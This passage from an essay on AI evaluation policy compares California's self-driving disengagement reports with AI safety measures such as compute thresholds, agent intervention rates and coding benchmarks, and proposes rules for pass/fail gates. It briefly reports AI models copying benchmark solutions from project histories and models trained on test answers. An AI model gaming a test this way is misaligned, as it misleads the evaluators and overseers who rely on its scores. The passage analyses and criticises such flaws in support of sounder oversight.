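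The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the people making the judgment. OpenAI supplied some of the evidence about Sol, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on private information. It advised the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

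That warning is a good argument for using a single number. A company can predict whether it will cross a fixed threshold, and an inspector can check the calculation. The threshold is also hard to waive, because an official under pressure may persuade himself that a risk is reasonable but can't deny that 3 × 10^25 is more than 10^25. A company can sway a regulator's judgment especially easily when the regulator depends on it for both the data and the expertise to interpret it.

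But only some numbers have these advantages. Miles per disengagement depended on each company's judgment, so if used as a gate, it would have been as easy to influence as an expert opinion and harder to question.

It is better to use a number to start an investigation but never to end one. A compute threshold can work this way, since crossing it leads to more scrutiny. Uber's frequent interventions in Arizona would have justified the same response, but Cruise's excellent score in 2020 was no reason to stop investigating. California's new mileage minimums also fit this approach, because reaching them only makes a company eligible to apply.

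### Designing a gate

The California record suggests some rules for using a count to decide whether a system passes. The most basic is to fix the counting rule and the denominator before the first report. This problem already affects AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists a "human intervention rate" among its safety measures, meaning how often a supervisor has to approve, correct or undo an agent's work. This measure closely resembles the disengagement rate, and the paper gives formulas for calculating it both per task and per step.

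Suppose two agents each complete 100 tasks, and a supervisor intervenes 20 times for each agent. One agent takes ten steps per task and the other takes 50. Both average 0.2 interventions per task, but the first averages 0.02 per step and the second 0.004. The second looks five times better per step only because it takes more steps to do the same work.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" to settle such questions early. Evaluators would first state the claim they want to test, then specify the events, the opportunities for those events, the conditions and who controls the data. The DMV, by contrast, collected the counts first and later considered using them in permit decisions.

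A gate should also never penalize a cautious intervention. A supervisor who approves every action without reading it will have no corrections to report, so a low intervention rate can indicate carelessness. Routine approvals and precautionary stops should go in a separate column that doesn't affect the score. Evaluators can then look for the more worrying cases, where a supervisor intervened too late or not at all.

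Totals should be published with details of the events they count. A company that learns why a rival's car missed a traffic sign can check its own cars for the same fault, but the rival's yearly total doesn't give it enough information to do that. Bauranov (2026), in *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, points to aviation, where one operator's serious failure leads to mandatory changes for everyone else. US airlines had no passenger deaths in ten of the last 15 years. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, call for a similar system of incident reports for AI, partly because many risks may appear only after release.

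Publishing everything is harder for AI benchmarks because later models may train on the published tasks. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by keeping some tasks private while describing the failures and how they marked them.

Outsiders should check those marking decisions, because even careful reviewers disagree. OpenAI's engineers and its AI-assisted review agreed on the type of flaw in only 74 percent of cases. Benchmark maintainers should also respond to the problems outsiders report. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor says that 15 to 24 percent of the benchmark's tasks were unsolvable and that its maintainers did not reply when told. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark before OpenAI did because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of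 popular AI coding test is broken*.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report on how the state should govern advanced AI, adopts the motto "trust but verify". Applying it to disengagement reports would have meant auditing the takeovers that companies left out of them.

Finally, the people who introduce a measure should plan how to retire it. They can state in advance what would make them stop using it, and itemize any changes they make in the meantime. METR (2026) itemized its changes when it revised its time-horizon tasks in January, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Running the old and new versions side by side also shows readers how much of a change in the score comes from the new tasks. California had no such overlap, because its last annual reports covered a period that ended months before the new monthly reports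 began.

A retired measure can also stay in use for years. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, a June 2026 paper, still calls the disengagement data one of the most reliable public sources on how dependable these systems are. It shows Pony.ai improving from 9,500 miles per disengagement in 2020 to 47,085 in 2023. It lists a 34 percent improvement for 2021, the year a driverless Pony.ai car crashed in Fremont.

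### Where the comparison fails

California never set a passing disengagement rate, so its record shows only what happened when journalists, investors and campaigners treated a count as a score. It can't show what would have happened if the DMV had required companies to meet a threshold. Companies would have had a stronger reason to undercount. The DMV might also have defined disengagements more clearly and audited the filings, because a company that failed would have challenged the result. The rules for designing a pass/fail threshold are therefore inferred from a case where the number was never used as one.

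AI evaluators can repeat a test, which the DMV could not do. OpenAI gave its earlier model 64 attempts at each SWE-bench task before choosing which tasks to audit. ARC Prize could run Astra in two harnesses and measure the difference. Nobody could send a Cruise car and a Waymo car through the same San Francisco intersection with the same pedestrians, then repeat the trip with a different test driver.

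In other ways, AI models are harder to judge than cars. A model may have been trained on the answers to its test, whereas a car can't be trained on next year's traffic. Cars also crash often enough that researchers could compare crash rates with disengagement rates and find that the two didn't reliably correspond. Dangers such as fully automated AI research have no similar history of events to compare with benchmark scores, so a misleading score could stay in use for a long time before anyone had the data to show it was wrong.
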